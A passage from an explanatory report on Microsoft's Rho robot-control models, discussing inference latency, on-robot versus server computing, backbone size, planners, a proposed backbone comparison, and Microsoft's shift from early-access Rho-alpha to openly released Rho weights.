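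These times would affect Rho similarly. At 30 commands per second, the 25 commands that Rho executes from each chunk last 0.83 seconds. If the arms stood still while the model computed the next chunk, a delay of 60 milliseconds would lengthen a task by about 7%, and a delay of 440 milliseconds would lengthen it by about 53%. Real-time chunking can remove the pause, but the new commands are then based on old pictures. An object moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 0.6 centimetres in 60 milliseconds. In 440 milliseconds it travels 4.4 centimetres, which is more than the length of the components in Microsoft's electronics task.

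Larger or older designs are much slower. Running at 16-bit precision, OpenVLA takes 842 milliseconds to produce a single command, according to Jetson AI Lab, a site with tutorials for Nvidia's Jetson computers. π0.5 produced 50 commands on the Orin in about half that time.

DreamZero, a world-action model built on video prediction, is at the other extreme. Pohland and colleagues found that it needed more than 120 gigabytes of memory and took 6.2 seconds per query on the A100 and 19.3 seconds on the Thor. It responds in less than a second only on a pair of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Bagaria and colleagues cite such delays, along with the cost of training, as disadvantages of building on a video model. But they expect to use video backbones in future versions of Rho as the technology matures.

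### Whether the model has to run on the robot

A robot can also send its pictures to a larger computer and receive commands in return, which would make a bigger backbone practical. In September 2026, the month of the Rho report, Microsoft's research blog published *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), which reports that moving a model off the robot can improve task success. The evidence appears to be the study by Pohland and colleagues, since Ananthanarayanan and Foukas worked on both.

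Moving π0.5 from the Orin to an A100 over a network raised success from 30% to 80%. The Thor matched the A100 without a network, so the faster computer the robot needed could be on board.

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports a similar speed advantage for remote computers. Four models, including the very small SmolVLA, ran on a Thor and on two servers that received the pictures over Wi-Fi. The servers responded up to about three times as fast, even counting network time. So a model small enough to run on the robot can still run faster on a server, though the tape experiment suggests that the extra speed may not produce more successes.

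Networks also cause problems. Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 on a DGX Spark, a desktop workstation, and added a network delay that varied considerably and averaged 10 milliseconds in each direction. Success fell from 80% to 70%, then returned to 80% when they replaced the workstation with the A100. They attribute the drop to the network. If they again made 20 attempts, the drop amounts to two more failures, which could easily be chance.

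Sending pictures also takes up network capacity. Three cameras sending 30 pictures per second without loss of quality used about 100 megabits per second, so a few dozen robots could overload a network. When the team compressed the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second, the robot succeeded less often.

Rho should need far less than 100 megabits per second on average, because it shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and the robot could do this before sending. Three such pictures in full colour take up 4.7 megabits uncompressed, so a query every 0.83 seconds would average about 5.7 megabits per second. That is less than the lowest compressed rate in the test, and the pictures would lose no more quality than they already do when Rho shrinks them. They would still have to arrive quickly, and sending all three over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 47 milliseconds, so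 a faster connection or light compression would help.

For battery-powered robots, power use can matter more than speed. Pohland and colleagues estimated the effect on Stretch 3, a wheeled robot that has a 216-watt-hour battery and uses about 30 watts for its motors and sensors. With a 6-watt computer that only passes data to a server, the battery would last six hours. The Thor could drain it up to 160% faster, in about 2.3 hours. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* cites a smaller loss, of up to about 45% of a robot's operating time. Rho's three robots are stationary, so this argument for a small model hardly applies to them.

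A shared server can also save money. One A100 took about 158 milliseconds to answer four π0.5 requests at once, almost as fast as if each of the four robots had its own Thor. Sharing works less well when the server also runs other demanding programs. When the A100 also had to build a map from video, π0.5's response time rose by 75% or 230%, depending on how the chip divided its time.

The main risk of running the model remotely is a lost connection. A chunk from Rho holds about one second of movement, so the arms would soon have nothing left to execute. In Microsoft's experiments, a safety program stopped the robot if commands were interrupted. Such stops are acceptable in a laboratory, but not on a production line if they happen several times an hour.

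SemiAnalysis predicts in *Where does a robot think* that large developers such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind will run most of the model in data centres and keep a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. It expects smaller companies to start with models that fit on the robot, because their first robots will work in narrow, controlled settings. As these companies grow, cost and performance would decide their mix of on-robot and data-centre computing.

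*VLA-ULAP* (2026) describes a system that combines a large model on a server with a very small one on the robot, which predicts some of the action chunks from the latest pictures and recent commands. In simulation, the robot made 45% to 77% fewer requests to the server and kept 95% to 98.5% of its original success rate. In trials with a physical SO-101 arm, requests fell by about 70% with no observed loss. On two simulated tasks with moving objects, the combination beat π0.5 alone by 11.0 and 15.5 percentage points, because the small model could react sooner. The large backbone in such a system can therefore be slower.

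The simplest solution for Rho's own robots is a workstation next to the table, connected by cable, which needs no battery and avoids most of the network delay. On hardware as fast as an A100, a model that took twice as long as π0.5 would still respond sooner than the Thor did in the tape experiment. Microsoft's argument about the control loop therefore rules out a backbone of 50 billion parameters on a single chip, and perhaps one of 15 billion, but it doesn't show that 4.7 billion is better than 8 billion.

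### Whether a larger backbone would control better

Phi-Phy is small for a language model but not for the backbone of an open VLA. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey, companies with closed models use much larger backbones, comparable to the leading general-purpose models. If a larger backbone improves control, Rho gives up some performance for its speed.

Xiaomi's results are the most direct evidence that a model's size affects how well it controls a robot. Xiaomi pretrained versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with different numbers of parameters and amounts of data, trained them further on robots, and tested them in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. Success rose steadily with both size and data and showed no sign of levelling off.

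A larger Rho would not necessarily improve in the same way. A larger model can store more of what it learns, but it needs enough data to use that capacity. Xiaomi had 100,000 hours of recordings for pretraining and more than 7,200 hours from its own robots for the next stage, while Microsoft had fewer than 300 hours of physical demonstrations per robot for midtraining. The extra parameters might still help Rho recognise unfamiliar objects, since that knowledge comes mostly from web data, but they would probably improve its movements less.

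Xiaomi also finetuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and π0.5 on four new tasks, such as packing a phone and refilling a printer. With an average of less than 10 hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 75% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time. With up to four times as many demonstrations, their success rates rose to 85% and 53%. The models differ in data and design as well as size, so these results don't show how much a bigger backbone contributes.

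*VLA Foundry* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It compares two VLAs with the same action network design. The first has 1.7 billion parameters, and its developers trained every part of it themselves. The second has 2.1 billion parameters and uses Qwen3-VL-2B, an existing model from Alibaba, as its backbone. The second did better in simulation, and it also beat an earlier robot model from the same developers by more than 20 percentage points. The paper concludes that "a stronger and larger VLM backbone yields stronger VLA performance". But Qwen3-VL also had much more training on images and text, which seems a likelier cause of the improvement than 400 million extra parameters.

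The results are less clear when many backbones are compared under the same conditions. *VLM4VLA*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most systematic of the studies covered so far. It tested nine open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL in four sizes from 2 to 30 billion parameters, although the largest uses only about 3 billion at a time. The researchers added one special token to each model's input and a small network that turned the output for that token into an action chunk. These additions increased the parameter count by less than 1%, so differences in performance had to come almost entirely from the backbone. Each model saw a single 224-by-224-pixel image and did not receive the arm's position, which it might have used as a shortcut.

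The team then ran every model through three simulators:

- In Calvin, each model attempted 1,000 sequences of up to five tasks in a scene that differed from those in training.
- In SimplerEnv, it had 24 attempts at each of four tasks, such as stacking cubes or picking up a carrot.
- In LIBERO's group of long tasks, it had 50 attempts at each of ten.

The models' general ability poorly predicted their ranking, which changed from one simulator to another. A company that chose its backbone using a single simulator might therefore choose the wrong one. In another experiment, control improved when the researchers taught the vision encoder to predict robot movements before the main training, even if they then froze the encoder. This suggests that the encoder had not been supplying all the visual information that movement requires, a problem that a larger language decoder would not have fixed.

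These results support Microsoft's decision to save parameters in the language part, but they have two limitations. Zhang and colleagues used a simple output network instead of flow matching, whose randomness would have made the comparison noisier. Their tests also used short, plain instructions, which may hide the benefits of a larger language model. RT-2's 55-billion-parameter version did better than the 5-billion one with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where broad knowledge is more useful.

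### Instructions, and larger models as planners

If a small backbone has a hidden weakness, it is most likely in language, which Microsoft hasn't tested systematically in Rho. In the BusyBox trials, each of the ten attempts in a category had a different instruction, such as "Flip the bottom switch on with the left gripper", and Rho succeeded in 90% of all attempts. It had to tell apart colours, positions and grippers. But the finetuning data covered the same six categories, so the trials don't show what Rho would do if a person said "Turn on the lower one, use your left hand".

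A request can also depend on factual knowledge. To follow "Pack whatever an electrician would need", the robot must identify which tools on the table an electrician uses. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would probably have learned this. Phi models can store fewer facts, and finetuning Rho on a single task does nothing to preserve the ones it has learned.

One solution is to leave this work to a larger model, which would read the request, look at the table and send Rho a series of simple instructions, such as "Put the red screwdriver in the toolbox". The larger model would not need to be fast. In the study by Pohland and colleagues, a planner with 3 billion parameters took 1.2 seconds on the A100 to write 32 tokens, or perhaps two dozen words. That is far too slow to steer an arm, but acceptable between steps of a job.

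Bagaria and colleagues, citing early results, say that VLAs perform significantly better when GPT-6 Astra supervises them. They did not try this with Rho and list it as a question for future work. They also connect it to the untested language ability, since a planner communicates with the VLA in words and its plans help only to the extent that the VLA understands them. A planner can partly avoid this problem by using only phrases from the VLA's training, but then the robot can do only what those phrases cover.

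This arrangement makes a small backbone easier to defend, because the VLA no longer needs to know much about the world. Phi models are known for being unusually good at reasoning for their size, but that strength would matter less with a planner above Rho, which would leave it little reasoning to do. Rho would instead need accurate vision and reliable understanding of short commands.

Large models may also move beyond planning. In the tube-insertion experiment with touch, GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly. That task allows time for each movement, but small, fast models still have an advantage in tasks that don't, such as folding a shirt or catching a falling tool.

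### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows what Phi contributes to Rho. Bagaria and colleagues tested the action expert's width, depth and attention heads, the learning rate, the pretraining data and midtraining. They didn't test another backbone or a different size of Phi-Phy, so Rho's wins over π0.5 could come from Phi-Phy, the action expert, the training data or the extra practice on one robot.

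Replacing Phi-Phy while keeping the rest of the recipe the same would settle the matter. Four comparisons would answer most of the open questions.

| Backbones to compare | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Phi-Phy and Qwen3-VL-4B | Whether Phi is better than another family at a similar size |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, 4B and 8B | How much size matters within one family |
| Phi-Phy and Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | What Rho lost by using the smaller model |
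| Phi-Phy with and without the 6 million added records | Whether the pointing, counting and comparison data helped |

Each version would go through the same pretraining, finetuning and tests. Using identical settings would favour Phi-Phy, however, because Microsoft chose Rho's settings with Phi-Phy as the backbone. For example, block 14 may be a good place to connect the action expert to Phi-Phy but a bad one in Qwen3-VL. The researchers should therefore try a few connection points and learning rates for each backbone, and give Phi-Phy no more tries than the others.

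They would also need to train each version several times. Two runs with the same backbone can differ by a few percentage points, so with only one run per backbone, they could mistake such a difference for an effect of Phi.

The number of attempts also limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. Rho had 2,400 attempts on RoboEval. If two models both succeed around 70% of the time, that many attempts each will usually reveal a difference of about four points. Thirty attempts each, the number in most of Microsoft's physical tests, will reliably reveal only a difference of about 33 points. No plausible effect of the backbone is that large, except that of having no pretrained backbone at all. The comparison would therefore have to rely mostly on simulation, with a few hundred physical attempts per model to check that the ranking holds. It should include simulators other than RoboEval,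 since Microsoft tuned Rho on RoboEval and rankings vary between simulators.

The tests should include reworded instructions and objects that never appeared in the robot data, because a larger or broader backbone could help most with those. The researchers should also time every version on the same computers, such as an A100 and a Thor. If an 8-billion-parameter backbone raised success by five points and still responded within 150 milliseconds, Microsoft's reason for preferring a smaller one would largely disappear. If it took 400 milliseconds to respond on the Thor, the tape experiment suggests that the robot would lose more from the delay than it gained from the backbone.

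Microsoft probably had enough compute to run a basic comparison of backbones. To choose Rho's design and settings, the team pretrained about a dozen versions on 15% of the robot data, using 16 B200 chips for each. Three or four more runs with other backbones would have been a modest addition. Outsiders can do only part of this comparison with the released weights, because some of the pretraining data is proprietary.

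In explaining why they used a vision-language model rather than a video model, Bagaria and colleagues also mention the opportunity to distill a backbone with physical knowledge from Phi. Microsoft owned the larger Phi model, and that model's developers worked on Rho, so they could add pointing and counting to the backbone's main training mixture. They could not have done this with a finished model from Google or Alibaba. This is a sensible reason to use Phi even if another backbone of the same size would have controlled the robot equally well.

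## Who could use the model: from application-only access to open weights

In January 2026, organisations outside Microsoft had to apply for permission to use Rho-alpha, its Phi-based robot model. In September, Microsoft put the weights of Rho on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. That release did not include Rho-alpha's weights, which Microsoft does not appear to have published elsewhere.

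### The early access programme

Microsoft aimed its Research Early Access Program at robot manufacturers, businesses that use robots, and integrators, which set up robots in customers' factories or warehouses. Organisations could express interest through an online form linked from the announcement. The announcement did not give selection criteria, a price, a closing date or the number of places.

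Participants could evaluate Rho-alpha on their own robots and help shape Microsoft's robotics models and tools, but Microsoft did not say whether it would send them the weights or run the model on its own servers. The second seems more likely, because Microsoft's longer-term plan was for customers to train and adapt "their own cloud-hosted physical AI" with their own data. If Microsoft hosted the model, participants could measure how often Rho-alpha succeeded, but could not examine its neural network or keep using it after Microsoft switched it off.

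The only participant that Bagaria and colleagues name is Teradyne Robotics, the parent of Universal Robots, which makes the UR5e arms in the January videos. They thank Teradyne for technical support with their experiments on the UR AI Trainer, a robot with two of those arms. Because this work used a Teradyne product, it does not show how Rho-alpha worked for a customer using it for practical tasks. The Rho team also thanks two colleagues for helping set up collaborations with industrial partners, but does not say who else joined the programme.

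### Whether Foundry ever offered Rho-alpha

In January, Microsoft promised to make Rho-alpha available on its cloud service, Foundry, "at a later date". In February, its Labs page still said "a future date". By June, Microsoft had rewritten the page and added a button labelled "Try on Microsoft Foundry".

The button is weak evidence that Foundry had begun to offer the model, because it is unclear whether it opened a working model, a description or another request form. In July, Microsoft still listed Rho-alpha on the same page as an "early-access research model", which would be an odd label for something any Foundry customer could use. The page also ended with an invitation to explore source code and research papers, although Microsoft had not published a paper on Rho-alpha, so much of the wording may have come from a standard layout for Labs projects. Access probably remained limited through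 July.

### What other developers allowed

Google DeepMind had taken a similar approach with its own VLA, Gemini Robotics, which it offered to selected testers. Physical Intelligence and Nvidia instead published weights for π0 and GR00T N1, and later for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Physical Intelligence seems to have kept a newer and better model, π0.7, to itself. MolmoAct2 was the most open of Rho's competitors, since its developers released their training data as well.

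Microsoft made other VLAs more widely available than Rho-alpha. It had already released Magma, and in 2026 it put MuseVLA on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. MuseVLA's weights take up 15 gigabytes and appear to use four bytes per number, which would mean a little under 4 billion parameters, not far below Rho-alpha's 5.22 billion. Microsoft tagged the model "Sensor-Fusion", so it probably uses more than ordinary camera images, as Rho-alpha did. Neither size nor extra sensors therefore explains why Microsoft limited access to Rho-alpha.

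### The case for limiting access

In January, Microsoft explained the restriction as a way to learn from participants. It wrote that manufacturers, integrators and users have "unique insights" into where robots could help. It was also still improving the model's training for two-armed tasks that interested the company and its partners. It did not give safety as a reason or mention commercial advantage.

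Limiting access to Rho-alpha can have prevented very little harm, because safety protections work the same way whoever holds the weights, and an inexperienced user who could not get the model could have downloaded π0 instead. Approving each user does let a developer ask whether they have such protections. In their physical tests of Rho, Bagaria and colleagues kept an operator within reach of an emergency stop, and the robots' low-level controllers enforced limits on movement. These protections matter because a bad command moves an arm straight away, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until a person acts on it.

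The model's unfinished state better explains why Microsoft limited access to applicants. According to TechTalks, using Rho-alpha with suction cups or many-fingered hands would have taken further training. Most people who downloaded the model would also have had no touch sensors to use with it. Microsoft was still developing the model's ability to learn from corrections. Outside users would have spent much of their time on problems the team already knew about and would have needed the team's help. This explanation fits the evidence but is an inference, because Microsoft never said it was holding the model back until it was ready.

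Early access can also bring in training data from partners' robots, but there is little sign that it did here. Bagaria and colleagues credit Scale AI, a data company, with recording the demonstrations on the UR AI Trainer, and list procuring proprietary data among Kolobov's jobs. They do not credit any programme participant with supplying recordings.

Commercial advantage is the most speculative reason. Microsoft sells cloud computing, and it could have charged for use of the model through Foundry if it had kept the weights private. But open weights can also help its cloud business, because most laboratories would have to rent chips to finetune Rho. A free model for the UR AI Trainer also makes that robot more attractive to Teradyne's customers.

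### The case for releasing the weights

In September, Bagaria and colleagues wrote that they were releasing Rho to support reproducibility and further use in research and industry. They wanted users to have a choice between the general model and one already trained on their robot.

Rho's design provides a more specific reason, which the team does not state. Users have to adapt the model before it works well on their task, and both ways of adapting it require access to its internals. Finetuning changes almost all of its parameters, and learning from corrections requires running the action expert backwards. On the FR3 Duo, the team used one initial estimate and three refinements for each backward step, so ten steps take 40 passes through the expert, plus ten more to check the answer by running forwards.

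A service that accepted pictures and returned arm commands would not allow any of this. Microsoft could have run the whole procedure on its own servers, but it would then have had to support every customer's arms, cameras and control software. Robot laboratories rarely have identical equipment, and getting even a good model to run on a new setup usually takes considerable engineering, which laboratories can do themselves if they have the weights.

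Open weights also let people without a stake in the result test the model. The Rho and MolmoAct2 teams each ranked their own model first on RoboEval, and a third group can now run both. *ManiPhysicsBench* (October 2026) is one example of outside testing. It assesses whether 19 robot models that anyone can download, including π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, handle objects without damaging them. Each model gets 12 simulated attempts per object.

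Rho is not among the 19, and timing may be the only reason. But the way Microsoft released Rho would also have made it harder to include. *ManiPhysicsBench* uses models that work on its two simulated platforms as released, and none of Rho's released robot-specific versions was trained for either. The Rho team had finetuned a version for LIBERO, one of the two platforms, but did not list it among the released models. Publishing that version would have been an easy way to attract outside tests.

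The main disadvantage of open weights is that a release is permanent. If Microsoft finds a dangerous fault in Rho, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot withdraw the copies that people already have.

### What Microsoft released in September

The release consists of Rho-base, the three versions midtrained for particular robots, code and one dataset. The code lets users finetune the models, adapt them through corrections and evaluate them. The dataset contains the roughly 2,000 BusyBox demonstrations that the team recorded on the YAM Box and used for its comparison with π0.5.

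Someone who wants to use a midtrained version with as little extra work as possible needs equipment close to Microsoft's.

| Released version | Arms | Cameras | Where the robot is used, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-YAM-Box | Two six-jointed YAM arms | Three Intel RealSense D405 | Mostly research laboratories |
| Rho-UR-AI-Trainer | Two UR5e arms with Robotiq grippers | Three Orbbec | Industry |
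| Rho-FR3-Duo | Two seven-jointed Franka Research 3 arms with Robotiq grippers | One ZED, two RealSense | Research and industry |

On all three robots, one camera watches the whole scene and one sits on each wrist. During training, the team randomly changed the colours in all pictures, and slightly rotated and cropped those from the scene camera. This should help Rho work with a camera slightly out of place. It probably would not be enough for a camera on the other side of the table, so a user with a different layout would probably need to record more demonstrations.

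The weights also cannot move a robot by themselves, because other software has to turn Rho's gripper targets into motor commands. On the YAM Box, this software converts each target into joint positions. On the other two robots, it uses impedance control, which makes an arm give way a bit like a spring when it meets resistance. Members of the Rho team built the control software for the YAM Box and FR3 Duo, but Bagaria and colleagues do not say whether the released code includes it. If it does not, a laboratory would have to write its own or adapt the manufacturer's software.

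### The licence and Microsoft's advice to users

The licence determines what people may do with Rho's weights once they have downloaded them. Some developers release weights for research only, while others allow commercial products. Bagaria and colleagues write that they want Rho to be useful in "practical industrial use cases", which suggests that Microsoft intends to allow commercial use. But their account of the release does not name a licence, and the MIT licence for MuseVLA, another Microsoft model, does not automatically cover Rho. A company that wants to put Rho into a product should read the download's terms before paying for finetuning.

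The team warns that finetuning works well only if the demonstrations represent the job well, and that learning from corrections depends on people making them promptly and consistently. It urges users to update a model only under human supervision, with safeguards suited to the robot, limits on where the arms can go, and "evaluation gates", tests the updated model must pass before it is used.

If a factory corrects Rho on 15 badly placed plugs, it would be sensible to test the updated model on both ordinary and difficult plug positions before using it. Microsoft's experiment left out the ordinary ones.

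Microsoft has no practical way to make users follow this advice. It could have required participants in an early access programme to run such tests. The change to open weights moved responsibility for safe use from Microsoft to whoever runs the robot.

### What stayed closed

Microsoft kept most of Rho's training data private. Some of the recordings used for pretraining are public, but Bagaria and colleagues describe the data for the three target robots as proprietary. The midtraining sets alone contain about 830 hours of physical demonstrations. One person recording 40 hours a week, with no breaks between attempts, would need about 21 weeks to record that much and would then have to cut out the mistakes.

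The team does not explain why it withheld the recordings. In January, Microsoft said it had combined open datasets with commercial ones, so it may not have the right to publish everything it used. It may also see the data as an advantage over competitors, who can download Rho but cannot easily train a better version without the same data.

The missing data does not prevent people from using Rho, but it limits which of Microsoft's results they can repeat.

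| Result | What a repeat requires | Is it in the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Rho's lead on RoboEval | Rho-base and finetuning code, plus the benchmark | Yes, except for the benchmark, which comes from another team |
| The tie with π0.5 on BusyBox | Rho-YAM-Box and about 2,000 demonstrations | Yes, except for the robot and the BusyBox |
| Rho's leads on the UR AI Trainer and FR3 Duo | The two midtrained versions and about 860 task demonstrations | The models are, but the demonstrations are not listed |
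| The benefit of mixing questions about images into pretraining | The robot recordings and the original Phi-Phy | Neither is listed |

Of the physical tests, outsiders can therefore most closely repeat the one in which Rho did not beat π0.5. To repeat the tests it won, a laboratory would have to record its own demonstrations. This is practical with 100 to 300 demonstrations per dataset, and similar results on new recordings would be more convincing than an exact repeat. But if there were a difference in the results, nobody could tell whether the model or the demonstrations had caused it.

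Microsoft did not list the original Phi-Phy as a separate download. Rho-base contains a backbone that started as Phi-Phy, but robot pretraining changed its parameters. Anyone who wants to know what Phi contributes needs the version from before that training for a fair comparison with another backbone.

Some versions of Rho are also unreleased. Jianlong Fu, a team member, has worked on versions based on world-action models, which Microsoft was still evaluating in September. The team tried several ways of adding touch to Rho but published none of the results.

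### Whether Rho is the successor to Rho-alpha

The attempts to add touch are among the strongest signs that Rho and Rho-alpha belong to one project. In their list of contributions, Bagaria and colleagues credit Tess Hellebrekers with designing early versions of Rho's architecture, experimenting with touch sensing in Rho, and setting up touch-sensing hardware on the UR AI Trainer. The system Microsoft filmed in January could also be described as a Phi-based model with touch sensing on a pair of UR5e arms.

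The same people and tasks appear in the work on Rho-alpha and Rho. The Robot Report attributed the text of the January announcement to Ashley Llorens, the Microsoft vice president whom the Rho team thanks for "sponsorship and guidance". Kolobov answered questions about Rho-alpha and then led Rho. In September the team also thanked Abhishek Gupta for his ideas on simulated training data, a subject on which he was quoted in January. Both models combine a Phi backbone with an action expert and were trained partly on movements from Nvidia's Isaac Sim. Microsoft showed each of them operating a BusyBox, packing a toolbox and inserting a plug. The acknowledgements also name Teradyne, which links the early access programme to Rho.

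But the September report does not call Rho a successor to Rho-alpha, which it never mentions in its main text, acknowledgements or list of contributions. Rho also lacks Rho-alpha's sense of touch, and its developers tested it only on stationary two-armed robots, whereas Microsoft was also evaluating Rho-alpha on humanoids. Rho's backbone came from a Phi model that was not finished when Microsoft announced Rho-alpha.

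Most likely, Rho-alpha was an early version of the model that became Rho, and the team later changed the backbone and dropped touch. The name fits, since developers often call an early test version an alpha, though Microsoft has not explained it. The company might also regard the September report as the technical description it promised in January. If so, the report describes a different version and leaves out Rho-alpha's size, the Phi model behind it and any measure of how much touch helped.
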